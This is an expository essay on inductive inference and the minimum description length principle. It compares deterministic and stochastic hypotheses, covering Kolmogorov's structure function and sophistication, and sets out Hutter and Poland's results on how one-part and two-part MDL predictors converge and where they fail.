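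*When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* (Lu, 2023) identifies exactly which classes allow a finite limit on mistakes for each hypothesis. The class must be a countable union of classes with finite Littlestone dimension. This dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on any predictor while keeping the answers consistent with some hypothesis in the class. A list of programs meets the condition because each program on its own has dimension zero. The class of all infinite sequences does not, because for any predictor there is a sequence that contradicts all its guesses.

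### One corrupted symbol

All these finite limits require some hypothesis in the class to fit the data perfectly. Suppose a 500-bit law describes a process exactly, but a faulty instrument records the wrong symbol at position 400,000. The law's prediction differs from the record, so the predictor eliminates the law permanently, despite its 399,999 correct predictions. If the class is small, it may then be empty. *Algorithms and Improved bounds for online learning under finite hypothesis class* handles this by eliminating hypotheses until none remain, then switching to a method that counts each hypothesis's mistakes.

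In a universal class, some programs survive, but they all encode the error. One runs the law and reverses its output only at position 400,000. Another reverses every symbol from that position onward and may be about as short. The two disagree about the next symbol, so the error can lead to further mistakes before the predictor returns to the law.

### The price of exceptions

Defenders of deterministic hypotheses can reply that the class still contains the law, as part of a program that combines it with a list of exceptions. With two symbols, the program needs only the position of each exception, since it can reverse the symbol the law gives there. Specifying a position among the first n symbols takes about log₂ n bits, or about 20 bits for a million symbols. A self-delimiting code takes closer to 30, and a position with a simple description, such as 2^18, can take fewer.

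The corrected program's weight is therefore smaller than the law's by a factor of about 2^20 to 2^30, and by a further fixed factor for the instruction to apply the list. The mistake limit rises from 500 to about 530, a small increase for one error.

Encoding the positions of k exceptions together takes fewer bits than encoding each one separately. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k positions out of n, so the list needs about log₂ C(n, k) bits. For a thousand exceptions in a million symbols, that is about 11,400 bits, or a little over 11 bits each. If exceptions keep occurring at random at this rate, the list grows indefinitely, by about 0.011 bits per symbol. With probability one, no finite program then fits the whole sequence, and the number of mistakes no longer has a fixed limit.

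The predictor may still do much better than the growing limit suggests. When errors are rare, nearly all of the remaining weight is on programs that predict the law's next symbol. A corrupted symbol then eliminates perhaps 99.9% of the weight, which uses up ten bits of the allowance in one mistake, while the proof counts only one bit per mistake. A universal predictor can therefore come close to one mistake per corrupted symbol, but only if the class contains the enormous number of programs with different lists.

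The alternative is to reduce the weight of a program that makes a mistake without eliminating it. *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes* (2025) uses a version that starts with unequal weights and halves the weight of every hypothesis that predicts wrongly. When the majority is wrong, at least half of the total weight belongs to mistaken hypotheses and loses half its value, so at most three-quarters of the total remains. A law with initial weight w that has made k mistakes still has weight w · 2^(−k). Comparing the two quantities limits the number of mistakes m:

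m ≤ (log₂(1/w) + k) / log₂(4/3) ≈ 2.41 · (log₂(1/w) + k)

For the 500-bit law and a million predictions, the guarantees compare as follows. The figures for elimination leave out the fixed overhead of applying a list and the overhead of making the list self-delimiting.

| Corrupted symbols | Most mistakes with elimination and listed exceptions | Most mistakes when wrong programs lose half their weight |
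|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 1,204 |
| 1 | about 520 | 1,207 |
| 100 | about 1,970 | 1,445 |
| 1,000 | about 11,900 | 3,614 |

Elimination has the better guarantee when the data are clean or nearly clean, and halving does when errors are common. Halving also doesn't require the class to contain lists of exceptions. But under halving, a wrong prediction no longer refutes a program. Halving a program's weight after a wrong prediction and leaving it unchanged after a correct one is equivalent, after rescaling, to applying Bayes' rule to a hypothesis that gives the program's symbol a probability of 2/3 and the other symbol 1/3. A predictor that tolerates errors in this way is therefore already using stochastic hypotheses.

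## The view that hypotheses should be stochastic

Statisticians usually want a hypothesis to describe the regular part of the data and leave the rest as noise. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic information theory*, give the example of a series of planetary observations. One part of a short description of these data contains the law of gravity and the settings for the observations, and another part contains the measurement errors. An astronomer cares mostly about the first part. A deterministic program that prints every observation has to contain both parts and need not separate them.

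Two-part MDL turns this preference into a rule by separately counting the bits needed to describe the law and the noise. Jorma Rissanen formulated the principle in 1978, and Wallace and Boulton had proposed a version of it in 1968, as Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin note in *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (2023).

### A thousand flips of a biased coin

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 1/4, and a record of 1,000 flips contains exactly 250 heads. Listing the flips one by one takes 1,000 bits. A code designed for this coin is shorter. At −log₂ q bits for an outcome of probability q, each head costs 2 bits and each tail about 0.415 bits:

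250 · 2 + 750 · 0.415 ≈ 811 bits

Anyone decoding the record also needs the bias, but a rough value is enough. Five bits can specify one of 32 evenly spaced values, so the stated bias is always within 1/64 of the observed frequency. For this coin, an error of that size lengthens the code for the flips by less than one bit, so a sixth bit would add more length than it removed. The whole description takes about 816 bits, plus a fixed number for the decoding instructions.

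Semenov and colleagues describe a different two-part code for such records. It gives the number of heads, then the record's position in a list of all records with that many heads. The number of heads takes about 10 bits, since it can be anything from 0 to 1,000. There are about 2^806 records with 250 heads, so the position takes 806 bits, and the total is again about 816.

MDL also penalizes needless detail. A hypothesis with one probability of heads after a head and another after a tail needs a second number, which takes four or five more bits to state. If the flips are independent, the second number shortens the code for the flips by less than one bit on average, so MDL usually selects the simpler hypothesis.

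A deterministic program can match this total. It consists of the decoding instructions, the five bits for the bias and the 811 bits for the flips, and it prints exactly this record. Gács gives the general form of the argument. For any computable probability distribution μ,

K(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K(μ) + constant

He also shows that a record x drawn from μ rarely has a program much shorter than −log₂ μ(x) bits. The chance that it has one more than 20 bits shorter is less than one in a million. For typical data, one-part and two-part MDL therefore produce descriptions of nearly the same length.

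If someone flips the same coin another thousand times, the five bits for the bias remain useful, but the 811 bits for the old flips do not. The deterministic program combines all of these bits in one string, and the string's length of 816 bits doesn't show where the useful part ends. Grünwald and Vitányi make a similar point about sending a picture of rain through a narrow channel. The sender can transmit only that the picture shows rain, and the receiver can fill in the drops at random.

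M's forecasts do not have this problem. The advantage of stochastic hypotheses here is that a single one can express the law.

### Where the law ends and the noise begins

A two-part description leaves open where to divide it, because one can always move some of the noise into the law. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov studied this problem using finite sets of strings as models. The first part of the code describes a set that contains the data, and the second gives the data's position in that set. Four such models for the coin record compare as follows. The figures leave out fixed overhead, including the bits that specify the number 1,000, and assume that 25 of the first 100 flips are heads.

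| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the record, given the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records of 1,000 flips | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All records with 250 heads | 10 | 806 | 816 |
| All records with 250 heads and the same first 100 flips | 91 | 725 | 816 |
| This record alone | 816 | 0 | 816 |

The last three models tie, although only the second looks like a reasonable account of the coin. Kolmogorov's solution, which he presented in the early 1970s, was to look at how the fit improves as the model becomes more complex. The Kolmogorov structure function of a string x is

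h_x(α) = min { log₂ |S| : S contains x and K(S) ≤ α }

Here |S| is the number of strings in S. The function gives the size, in bits, of the smallest set that contains x and has a description of at most α bits. For the coin record, it drops from 1,000 to 806 over roughly the first ten bits, which specify the number of heads. After that, each bit added to the model removes only one bit from the second part, so the total length stays the same. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, identify this stretch of the curve with overfitting, because the added bits only copy noise into the model.

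An algorithmic sufficient statistic is a description of a set S for which the two-part code is as short as the shortest program for x, up to a constant:

K(S) + log₂ |S| = K(x) + constant

The name comes from the statistician R. A. Fisher, who called a summary sufficient if it contains all the relevant information in a sample. For flips of a coin with unknown bias, the frequency of heads is such a summary. The minimal sufficient statistic is the one with the smallest K(S), and it marks where the law ends. For most records with 250 heads, it is the set of all records with 250 heads. Grünwald and Vitányi point out that a record can have much more regularity than this. If all 250 heads came first, the record would have a far shorter description, and the set would no longer be sufficient.

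Sophistication is the number of bits in this law. Given a small allowance of c bits, the sophistication of x is the smallest K(S) among sets S that contain x and satisfy K(S) + log₂ |S| ≤ K(x) + c. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) explains it as the number of bits in a near-minimal program that must be "interesting code" rather than random data. Moshe Koppel, who introduced the term in the 1980s, used programs instead of sets. A million zeros and a million fair coin flips both have very low sophistication, although their values of K are at opposite extremes.

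One can also ask how well a model fits, apart from how short a code it gives. The randomness deficiency of x in S is

δ(x | S) = log₂ |S| − K(x | S)

where K(x | S) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given S. It is near zero if x is a typical member of S. For the coin record and the set of all records, it is about 184 bits. At most a fraction of about 2^(−184) of all records are so compressible, which is a strong reason to reject the fair coin.

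Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that, among all sets with K(S) ≤ α, the one that gives the shortest two-part code also has the smallest randomness deficiency, up to terms that grow logarithmically with the length of the data. The result is a strong argument for MDL because it holds for every individual string, whereas most statistical guarantees hold only with high probability. However, the method is not practical, because no algorithm can tell when a search has reached the shortest two-part code, although one can approach it from above by trying more and more programs.

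Vereshchagin and Shen (2015), in *Algorithmic statistics revisited*, report that the structure function h_x(α) also equals, up to logarithmic terms, the smallest total log loss on x that a prediction program of at most α bits can achieve. A predictor that always assigns heads a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 1,000 bits on the coin record, and one that always assigns it 1/4 has a loss of 811 bits. A predictor with the whole record built in has no loss, but it needs a program of about 816 bits.

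### Comparing hypotheses that are all wrong

The arguments so far are about describing data, but others are about how people learn. One is that stochastic hypotheses can be ranked before anyone has thought of the right one. Suppose two people disagree about whether the coin has a bias of 0.3 or 0.5, and neither has considered the true value, 0.25. The record takes about 820 bits to encode with a bias of 0.3 and 1,000 with a bias of 0.5, so the data favor 0.3 by a factor of about 2^180. Using 0.3 takes only 9 bits more than using the true value. The deterministic hypothesis "always tails" predicts three-quarters of the flips correctly, but the first head eliminates it.

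Someone who prefers deterministic hypotheses could reply that M already contains one family of programs that plays the same role as the 0.3 hypothesis and another that plays the same role as the 0.5 hypothesis. This is correct, but one has to group the programs into these families before one can say that 0.3 did better than 0.5.

Another argument is that stochastic hypotheses keep the prior separate from the likelihood, the probability that a hypothesis gives to the data. In the coin example, the five bits for the bias correspond to a prior weight of 2^(−5), and the 811 bits for the flips correspond to a likelihood of 2^(−811). A deterministic program combines the two in a single weight of 2^(−816). Keeping them separate helps people who disagree about priors. If one person considers a biased coin a thousand times less plausible than another does, their comparisons with a fair coin differ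 by about 10 bits. The likelihoods favor a bias of 1/4 over a fair coin by 189 bits, so both people should reach the same conclusion. An idealized predictor would not need the separation, because its forecasts depend only on the product of the prior and the likelihood.

Determinists object that a stochastic hypothesis mistakes ignorance for a feature of the world. MDL theorists need not accept this description of their view. Grünwald and Vitányi say that MDL treats probability distributions as "representation languages for expressing useful properties of the data". On this reading, a distribution is neither the hidden source of the data nor anyone's degree of belief. Someone can believe that the details of each throw determine how the coin lands and still use the 1/4 hypothesis, because it gives a short description of the results without those details.

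A drawback of this answer is that the best hypothesis may not be the true one. Vereshchagin and Vitányi imagine 100,000 flips of a fair coin that happen to produce only zeros. They think a method that names the fair coin in this case is bad, even though its answer is correct. They aim to model the data as well as possible, since the true source may not be among the hypotheses.

### A hypothesis that fits everything

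The main difficulty for the stochastic view is that a fair coin can account for any data. It encodes any string using one bit per symbol. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in the longer survey *Algorithmic statistics*, note that for a string of n symbols, the hypothesis itself takes only about log n bits to describe, since only the length has to be stated.

Their 2015 survey compares 100 bits from a table of random numbers with 100 zeros. Most people would accept a fair coin as the explanation of the first string and reject it for the second, even though a fair coin produces each string with probability 2^(−100). Algorithmic information theory can justify this difference, which probability alone can't, because the zeros have a description much shorter than the string itself and the random-looking bits presumably don't. For the same reason, "it had to be exactly this string" is a good explanation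 of the zeros but a poor one of the random bits, for which the explanation is as long as the data.

Semenov and colleagues ask what a model is worth if it does not shorten the data at all. They answer that the fair-coin model rules out every much shorter description of the data. Finding one such description would refute it, so one can falsify the fair coin only by producing a better hypothesis, whereas a deterministic hypothesis fails at its first wrong symbol.

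It is also impossible to prove that a long record has no pattern, even if it has none. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses Chaitin's incompleteness theorem, which implies that a given formal system can't prove that any particular string has a complexity above a certain constant.

How much this matters depends on what kind of predictor is doing the induction. When the data come from the pseudorandom generator, whose code and seed together take 1,256 bits, the fair coin gives the shorter description for roughly the first 1,256 symbols. After that, the generator's advantage grows by one bit with every symbol, and 20 symbols later it has about a million times the coin's weight. An idealized predictor has the generator in its class from the start, so the coin only delays its discovery of the generator.

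A human researcher has to find the generator first, and may think the search unnecessary if a hypothesis already fits everything. Vereshchagin and Shen mention the many gamblers who looked for laws of roulette and failed, after which scientists settled for a statistical description. They also accept that future scientists could discover a regularity in the same data. Schmidhuber criticizes this habit of not searching when he says that nobody has looked systematically for an algorithm behind quantum noise.

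Some strings have no adequate simple stochastic hypothesis. Kolmogorov called such data random only in a "negative" sense, because they are complex without being typical of any simple source. In extreme cases, the minimal sufficient statistic is essentially the string itself, so the whole string counts as law. Mathematicians can prove that these strings exist but can't point to a specific example. According to a theorem in the 2015 survey, a random process with a short program produces them only with negligible probability. They are therefore a serious problem for the stochastic view only if nature contains other kinds of sources.

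### How the permitted models affect the split

Critics can also argue that the line between law and noise is arbitrary because it depends on which models one permits. Vitányi, in *Meaningful Information*, describes the most extreme case. Suppose the permitted models include a universal machine, which can run any program. One can then name this machine as the law, using a small fixed number of bits, and move the real law into the second part of the code along with the noise. The total length barely changes, but every string has a sophistication of about zero.

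Vitányi avoids this by admitting only total programs, which halt on every input. This excludes a universal machine, since some of its programs run forever. With this restriction, he finds that three quite different classes (finite sets, computable probability distributions and total programs) assign the same amount of law to any string, up to a difference at most logarithmic in the string's length. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) cites this agreement as evidence that the definition is robust.

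The agreement has limits. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) shows that for some strings, changing the allowance c by a constant can change the sophistication by an amount proportional to the string's length. The amount of law also depends on how much data there is, even for a coin. If the coin's bias is an arbitrary number, a million flips justify stating it to about 10 bits, twice as many as a thousand flips do. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) counts such logarithmic growth in simple situations as a weakness of sophistication.

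More troubling, a model can pass all the tests of algorithmic statistics without describing anything that a scientist would recognize as a law. For any number m, we can list all strings of complexity at most m in the order in which some fixed algorithm finds them, and divide the list into blocks whose sizes are decreasing powers of two. A list of 13 strings would be divided into blocks of 8, 4 and 1. The block that contains x can serve as a model for x. Vereshchagin and Shen report that for every model of x, some block of this kind does at least as well on both complexity and fit, up to logarithmic terms. But the information in the block is only about how many strings have short programs, not about x.

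In their 2016 survey, Vereshchagin and Shen examine a possible repair. They call a model strong if a short total program can compute it from the data. For a string that starts with a meaningful part and continues with random bits, the natural model is the set of all strings with the same beginning. This model is strong because a program can read off the beginning and list the possible endings. The corresponding block from the list of simple strings may not be strong. Requiring models to be strong therefore rules out some of the unnatural ones, but some strings have no strong models of good quality except trivial ones, such as the set containing only the string.

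The alternative is to restrict the class using outside knowledge. Suppose someone encodes a 300-bit message as 1,000 bits so a receiver can correct errors, and 20 of the bits flip in transmission. Vereshchagin and Shen suggest modeling such data with Hamming balls, sets of all strings that differ from a central string in at most a given number of places. Here the center is the encoded message, so about 300 bits count as law, and the positions of the errors, about 138 bits, count as noise. If the class contains all finite sets, it includes the set of every string the receiver could get from any message with up to 20 errors. That set has a short description, and it gives about the same total code length as the Hamming ball. The minimal sufficient statistic then contains only the rules of the code, and the message itself counts as noise.

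Neither division is a mistake. An engineer studying the transmission system might want the rules of the code, while the receiver wants the message. Vitányi makes a related point about compressed sound files, which leave out frequencies that people can't hear. Whether those frequencies are noise depends on the listener, and the measure chosen for a model's errors has to take that into account.

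## Averaging all hypotheses or selecting one

A Bayesian mixture of deterministic programs can predict noisy data because it spreads its weight over many programs. A predictor that selects a single program cannot spread its weight this way, so its forecasts depend on whether its hypotheses are deterministic or stochastic.

People select a single hypothesis because averaging over all of them takes a lot of computation. Poland and Hutter (2005) note in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* that anyone who trains a model such as a neural network with a complexity penalty, and then predicts with that model alone, is roughly applying MDL.

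### A forecast from the shortest program

After the string x, one-part MDL compares Km(x0) with Km(x1), the lengths of the shortest programs for the two continuations, and predicts the symbol with the smaller value. To compare this method with the universal prior, Hutter turns the program lengths into weights:

m(x) = 2^(−Km(x))

M(x) is the sum of the weights of all programs whose output starts with x, while m(x) is the largest of these weights. After x, m gives the symbol a the value m(xa) / m(x), just as M gives it M(xa) / M(x).

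On almost every sequence that a computable source generates, m(x) stays within a constant factor of M(x), however long x becomes. Like M, m dominates every computable measure. Yet m can predict worse than M, because it can make a fixed error forever.

One of Hutter's examples uses a machine that reads a 1 and then copies the rest of its input tape, but holds back its output until the next 0 arrives. If x has n symbols, the machine prints x0 after reading 1x0, which has n + 2 bits. To print x1, it needs a further 0, so the shortest program is 1x10, with n + 3 bits. The extra bit makes m(x1) half of m(x0). When the two values are rescaled to sum to 1, m gives 0 a probability of 2/3 and 1 a probability of 1/3 at every step.

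If the data are tosses of a fair coin, both probabilities are always wrong by 1/6. M gives the correct probabilities on the same machine. The tape beginnings 1x10, 1x110, 1x1110 and so on all make the machine print x1. Their weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on of the weight of 1x0, so together they weigh the same as 1x0. One-part MDL counts only the first, 1x10.

Yet m(x) is always at least half of M(x) here. If x ends in 0, only one program contributes to M(x), and the two functions are equal. If x ends in 1, the shortest program has half the total weight.

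Hutter makes this machine universal by letting it run any other program after a long block of s + 1 zeros. These programs could change the result only by compressing the coin tosses by about s bits, which happens with probability at most about 2^(−s).

### Why the convergence proof does not apply

Solomonoff's convergence proof has one term for each prediction, and it works only if no term is negative on average. This requires the values given to 0 and 1 to sum to at most 1, and m violates that condition because it is not a semimeasure.

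In the coin example, m gives the following values before rescaling. The last column shows the average of log₂ (true probability / value given by m), which is the term in the proof.

| Last symbol of the data | Value for 0 | Value for 1 | Sum | Average term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | +1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 | −1/2 |

The positive and negative terms cancel, so the total can stay small while every rescaled prediction is wrong. Hutter points out that such failures refute a corollary in Li and Vitányi's textbook on Kolmogorov complexity, that choosing the symbol with the largest m is eventually equivalent to choosing the most probable symbol. Li and Vitányi had shown only that m and the true probability agree up to a constant factor, which can reverse a choice between two symbols.

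The violation also occurs with noiseless data. If a program prints the whole sequence, Km eventually stops growing, so m gives the correct next symbol a value of 1. Some program also prints the data so far followed by the other symbol, so that symbol's value is above zero and the two values sum to more than 1.

Replacing Km with K makes the predictor even worse. Hutter constructs a machine on which adding a 0 to the end of any string takes one bit more than adding a 1. A predictor that minimizes K then always predicts 1, even after a million zeros.

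### Probabilities that m cannot express

The fair coin example depends on a particular machine, but another failure occurs on every machine. Program lengths are whole numbers of bits, so the ratio m(xa) / m(x) is always 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 or some smaller power of 1/2.

Suppose each symbol is independently 1 with probability 3/8. The nearest available values are 1/4 and 1/2, each 1/8 away. The probability of 0 is 5/8, which is also at least 1/8 away from every available value. The predictor's error therefore never falls below 1/8, however much data it receives.

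Rescaling gives more values, but still leaves gaps. If the shortest programs for x0 and x1 differ in length by z bits, the rescaled probability of one symbol is 1/(1 + 2^z). The possible values are

…, 1/9, 1/5, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 4/5, 8/9, …

The probability 5/12 is halfway between 1/3 and 1/2, so if a source produces a 1 with that probability, the rescaled predictor's error never drops below 1/12.

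Rounding does not explain all of these errors in one-part MDL. Allowing fractional code lengths would fill the gaps, but the correct value for the fair coin, 1/2, was already available. The method still gave 1/3 and 2/3 because it left out the longer programs.

### What the errors cost

A wrong probability does harm only if it leads to a worse decision. Someone who only has to name the more likely symbol loses nothing by using 1/3 instead of 5/12. Hutter therefore also measures the predictor by its losses, and shows that one-part MDL can keep incurring more loss than necessary.

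One of his examples has two outcomes and three possible actions. We can think of it as choosing a coat when the probability of rain is 2/5 every day.

| Action | Loss if it rains | Loss if it stays dry | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coat | 1 | 0 | 2/5 |
| Light coat | 3/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Heavy coat | 0 | 2/3 | 2/5 |

The light coat is the best choice, but only someone who thinks the probability of rain is between 3/8 and 7/16 would choose it. None of the rescaled values of m fall in this range. The predictor takes no coat when the value is 1/3 or less, and the heavy coat when it is 1/2 or more. It loses 2/5 per day on average, which is 16/15 times the 3/8 it would lose with the light coat. Lowering the loss of the light coat to just above 1/3 raises the ratio to almost 6/5.

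The machine that holds back its output gives a larger ratio with only two actions. Suppose that wrongly predicting 0 has a loss of 1, wrongly predicting 1 has a loss of 2/3, and a correct prediction has no loss. For a fair coin, the expected loss is 1/3 for predicting 1 and 1/2 for predicting 0. But one-part MDL assigns 1 a probability of only 1/3, so it calculates expected losses of 4/9 for predicting 1 and 1/3 for predicting 0, and it predicts 0. Its actual expected loss is 3/2 times the optimum.

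Hutter proves a general version of this result. Unless one action is best whatever happens, there is a universal machine and a noisy source for which the loss of one-part MDL, with high probability, does not converge to the optimal loss. This includes the case where the loss is the number of wrong predictions.

These are worst cases, and Hutter does not claim that one-part MDL fails on sequences that arise in practice. Modest extra assumptions about the source or the losses might be enough to guarantee good predictions. For M, it is enough to assume that the source is computable.

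### One-part MDL without noise

One-part MDL is more likely to predict well when a deterministic program generates the data. m then gives the correct next symbol a value of 1 at all but a limited number of steps. Km never decreases as the data grow, and it rises by at least one bit whenever the correct symbol gets a value below 1. It can't exceed the length of the shortest program for the whole sequence, so if that program has 500 bits, the correct symbol gets a value below 1 at most 500 times.

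This guarantee doesn't prevent a wrong symbol from having a value of 1 at the same time. In *Sequence Prediction Based on Monotone Complexity* (2003), Hutter described the predictor's behavior on wrong symbols as unclear. By 2005 he had shown that the values of wrong symbols do go to zero, but this may take an enormous number of steps.

His example is a universal machine with a special set of s-bit programs. For s = 3, the program 000 prints zeros forever, and 111 makes the machine run an ordinary universal machine on the rest of the tape. The remaining six programs print between zero and five 0s, followed by a 1.

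Suppose the data are all zeros. At each of the first six steps, one three-bit program prints 0 next and another prints 1, and no shorter program fits the data with either bit added. One-part MDL therefore has a tie at each of these steps, and if it breaks every tie in favor of 1, it makes six errors. In general, with s-bit programs, it can make 2^s − 2 errors on this very simple sequence.

The mixture counts how many programs are on each side. Leaving aside the programs that begin with 111, one of the seven remaining programs prints 1 at the first step, one of the remaining six does so at the second, and so on. The total probability that M gives to the wrong symbol is about

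1/7 + 1/6 + 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 ≈ 1.6

For large s, this total is about s · ln 2. When s = 64, M's total error is about 44, while one-part MDL can make 2^64 − 2 errors (about 18 billion billion). Breaking ties at random would only halve that number.

This machine is hard to dismiss as unreasonable. It can run any program written for an ordinary machine after a 64-bit instruction, and algorithmic information theorists usually ignore differences of that size.

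Hutter gives two upper bounds on the total value that m assigns to wrong symbols. One is 2^Km, where Km is the monotone complexity of the whole sequence. The other grows only as the cube of Km, but it contains a constant factor that depends on the machine and can be exponentially large. He leaves open whether the constant is small for some natural universal machine.

*Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (Hutter, 2009) explains that the same gap exists for an ordinary list of sequences. With deterministic hypotheses, MDL uses the first one on the list that still fits, so it can make m − 1 errors if the true sequence is number m. A weighted majority vote, with weights proportional to 1/i² for sequence i, makes at most about 2 log₂ m errors. For the millionth sequence, these limits are 999,999 and about 40.

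### Selecting a stochastic hypothesis

Two-part MDL also uses a single hypothesis to predict, but that hypothesis can be stochastic. A short program can specify that each symbol is 1 with probability 3/8, so the predictor doesn't have to derive this number from a ratio of program lengths.

In the notation of the mixture, the hypothesis with the shortest two-part code is the one with the largest value of w(h) · h(x). Poland and Hutter distinguish two ways to predict with it:

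- The static method finds the best hypothesis for the data so far and uses its probability for the next symbol.
- The dynamic method finds the best hypothesis separately for x0 and x1, then compares the resulting code lengths with the one for x.

The static method is more common because it requires only one search. Both methods converge to the true probabilities with probability 1 if the class is countable and contains the true source. Poland and Hutter published a first version of this result in 2004.

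Their limits on the total error are much weaker than the mixture's. The table shows the limits on the expected total squared error, counting both symbols, when the true source has prior weight w. The last column is for a source that takes 20 bits to describe, so w = 2^(−20).

| Predictor | Limit on total squared error | With a 20-bit source |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian mixture | ln(1/w) | 14 |
| Dynamic MDL, rescaled | 2/w | 2.1 million |
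| Dynamic MDL | 8/w | 8.4 million |
| Static MDL | 21/w | 22 million |
| Static MDL, rescaled | 32/w | 34 million |

The last row matters only if some hypotheses are semimeasures, because the probabilities of a measure already sum to 1. Each extra bit in the description of the source adds about 0.7 to the mixture's limit but doubles every other limit in the table.

The proof for the dynamic method shows where the factor 1/w comes from. Let ϱ(x) be the largest value of w(h) · h(x) in the class. If the true source μ has weight w, then ϱ(x) is at least w · μ(x), so ϱ dominates μ as the mixture does. If ϱ were also a semimeasure, the mixture's limit would follow. But the best hypothesis for x0 can differ from the best one for x1, so ϱ(x0) + ϱ(x1) can exceed ϱ(x). For a class of measures, these excesses add up to at most 1 over all strings. But in the expected error, the excess at x is multiplied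 by μ(x) / ϱ(x), which can be as large as 1/w.

Despite the weak limits, two-part MDL avoids the permanent losses of one-part MDL. Poland and Hutter prove that for any bounded loss function, the predictor's average loss per step approaches that of someone who knows the true probabilities. In the coat example, the average loss would approach 3/8 if the class contained the hypothesis that the probability of rain is 2/5.

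The result also covers the class of all lower semicomputable semimeasures if a computable measure generates the data. This class contains M, so the length of the best two-part code for any string x exceeds −log₂ M(x) by at most a constant. Hutter noted in 2005 that the weights of two-part MDL are therefore even closer to M than m is, although they do not form a semimeasure either.

### When the slow limit is reached

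Poland and Hutter show with two examples that no general proof could improve the limits by more than a constant factor. The first has N equally weighted deterministic hypotheses. One prints ones forever, and the others switch from ones to zeros at different points. If the data are all ones, dynamic MDL produces a tie at each of the first N − 1 steps and gives both symbols a probability of 1/2. Its total squared error is (N − 1)/2, while the mixture's is at most ln N.

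In the second example, the hypotheses are one fair coin and N biased coins, all with equal weights. The biased coins land heads with probabilities 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, each half as far from 1/2 as the one before. The data come from the fair coin. In *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences*, Poland and Hutter proved that the total squared error of static MDL is at least (N − 4)/84. With 10,000 biased coins, static MDL's total is therefore at least 119, while the mixture's can't exceed about 9.2.

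The error comes from chance variation in the data. After n tosses, the share of heads usually differs from 1/2 by about 1/(2√n). If there are slightly more heads than tails, a slightly biased coin fits better than the fair one, and MDL selects it. The squared error is then roughly proportional to 1/n. The total squared error keeps growing until there are enough data to distinguish the fair coin from the least biased alternative, which takes a number of tosses exponential in N.

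Although both totals grow in proportion to N, the second example is much less worrying. In the first, the predictor gives the wrong symbol a probability of 1/2 for N − 1 steps, which could be the whole time it is in use. In the second, its error soon becomes small and keeps falling, but too slowly to keep the total low. Poland and Hutter call the second case tolerable and suggest that total error may be the wrong measure of how fast a predictor learns.

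The prior also matters. *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* (Poland and Hutter, 2006) shows that under mild conditions on the prior, the total error for a class of coins has a small limit, comparable to the mixture's for some important classes. For hypotheses that treat all symbols as independent draws from one distribution, others have proved that the error at each step shrinks quickly if the prior weights fall off fast enough. How far such results extend to data in which each symbol can depend on all earlier symbols is an open question, but the first example shows that some extra condition is necessary.

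### Forecasts of the whole future

The results so far concern predicting the next symbol. Some questions are about the entire future, such as whether every raven anyone will ever observe is black. A predictor could make ever smaller errors about each next raven and still be badly wrong about whether they are all black.

Hutter proved in 2009 that, for two-part MDL, the total variation distance between the selected hypothesis and the true source goes to zero with probability 1. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two hypotheses give to any event, including events about the infinite future. The theorem holds for any countable class that contains the true source, even if the symbols are dependent or the source's behavior changes over time.

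In the proof, Hutter compares each hypothesis Q with the true source P using the ratio Q(x) / P(x), which converges with probability 1 as the data x grow. If the ratio goes to zero, the code based on Q eventually becomes longer than the code based on P, and MDL stops selecting Q. If the ratio approaches a positive number, an extension of a 1962 theorem by Blackwell and Dubins implies that Q's forecasts of the whole future approach P's. These two cases complete the proof for a finite class. For an infinite class, Hutter also shows that MDL is unlikely to keep returning to more and more complex hypotheses.

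The theorem does not bound how long this takes, and no general bound is possible. Suppose the simpler of two hypotheses is "ones forever" and the true one is "n ones, then zeros". MDL is completely wrong about the distant future until the first zero appears, and n can be any number. For forecasts a fixed number of steps ahead, the total error has a finite bound for both MDL and the mixture, and this bound grows in proportion to the number of steps.

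The theorem also doesn't guarantee that MDL finds the true hypothesis. Poland and Hutter describe a class in which the true hypothesis predicts only zeros and has a prior weight of 1/8. Under its rival, the probability of a 1 is 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third and so on, so an endless run of zeros has a probability of about 0.29. If the rival has the remaining weight of 7/8, the product of its weight and this probability is about 0.25. This is more than 1/8, so MDL selects the rival forever, although the rival's forecasts soon become almost identical to the true ones.

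In other classes, the selected hypothesis can keep changing forever. Hutter deals with this by giving up on identifying the source and judging MDL only by its forecasts. That weakens one argument for selecting a stochastic hypothesis, that people can learn from it what law the data follow. The argument still holds for a class of coins, because MDL eventually settles on the true coin with probability 1.

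All these guarantees require the true source to be in the class or very close to a member of it. Hutter calls it an exaggeration to say that MDL, unlike Bayesian prediction, works without this condition. Poland and Hutter cite a 2004 result by Peter Grünwald and John Langford showing that both methods can do badly when the condition fails.

### Selecting a hypothesis that is only nearly the best

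Nobody can search through every program, so a practical predictor has to settle for a hypothesis whose code is nearly the shortest. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression*, examine how much the search can fall short before the guarantees fail. They give each hypothesis the score

λ · (bits for the hypothesis) + (bits for the data, given the hypothesis)

where λ sets how strongly the method penalizes complexity. Ordinary two-part MDL has λ = 1.

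If λ is at least 1 and the selected hypothesis always scores within a fixed C bits of the best one, the total squared error is finite and at most 336 · λ · 2^(C/λ) / w. With λ = 1, accepting a hypothesis up to 10 bits worse than the best therefore raises this bound by a factor of about 1,000. Li and colleagues also construct classes in which the error grows in this way.

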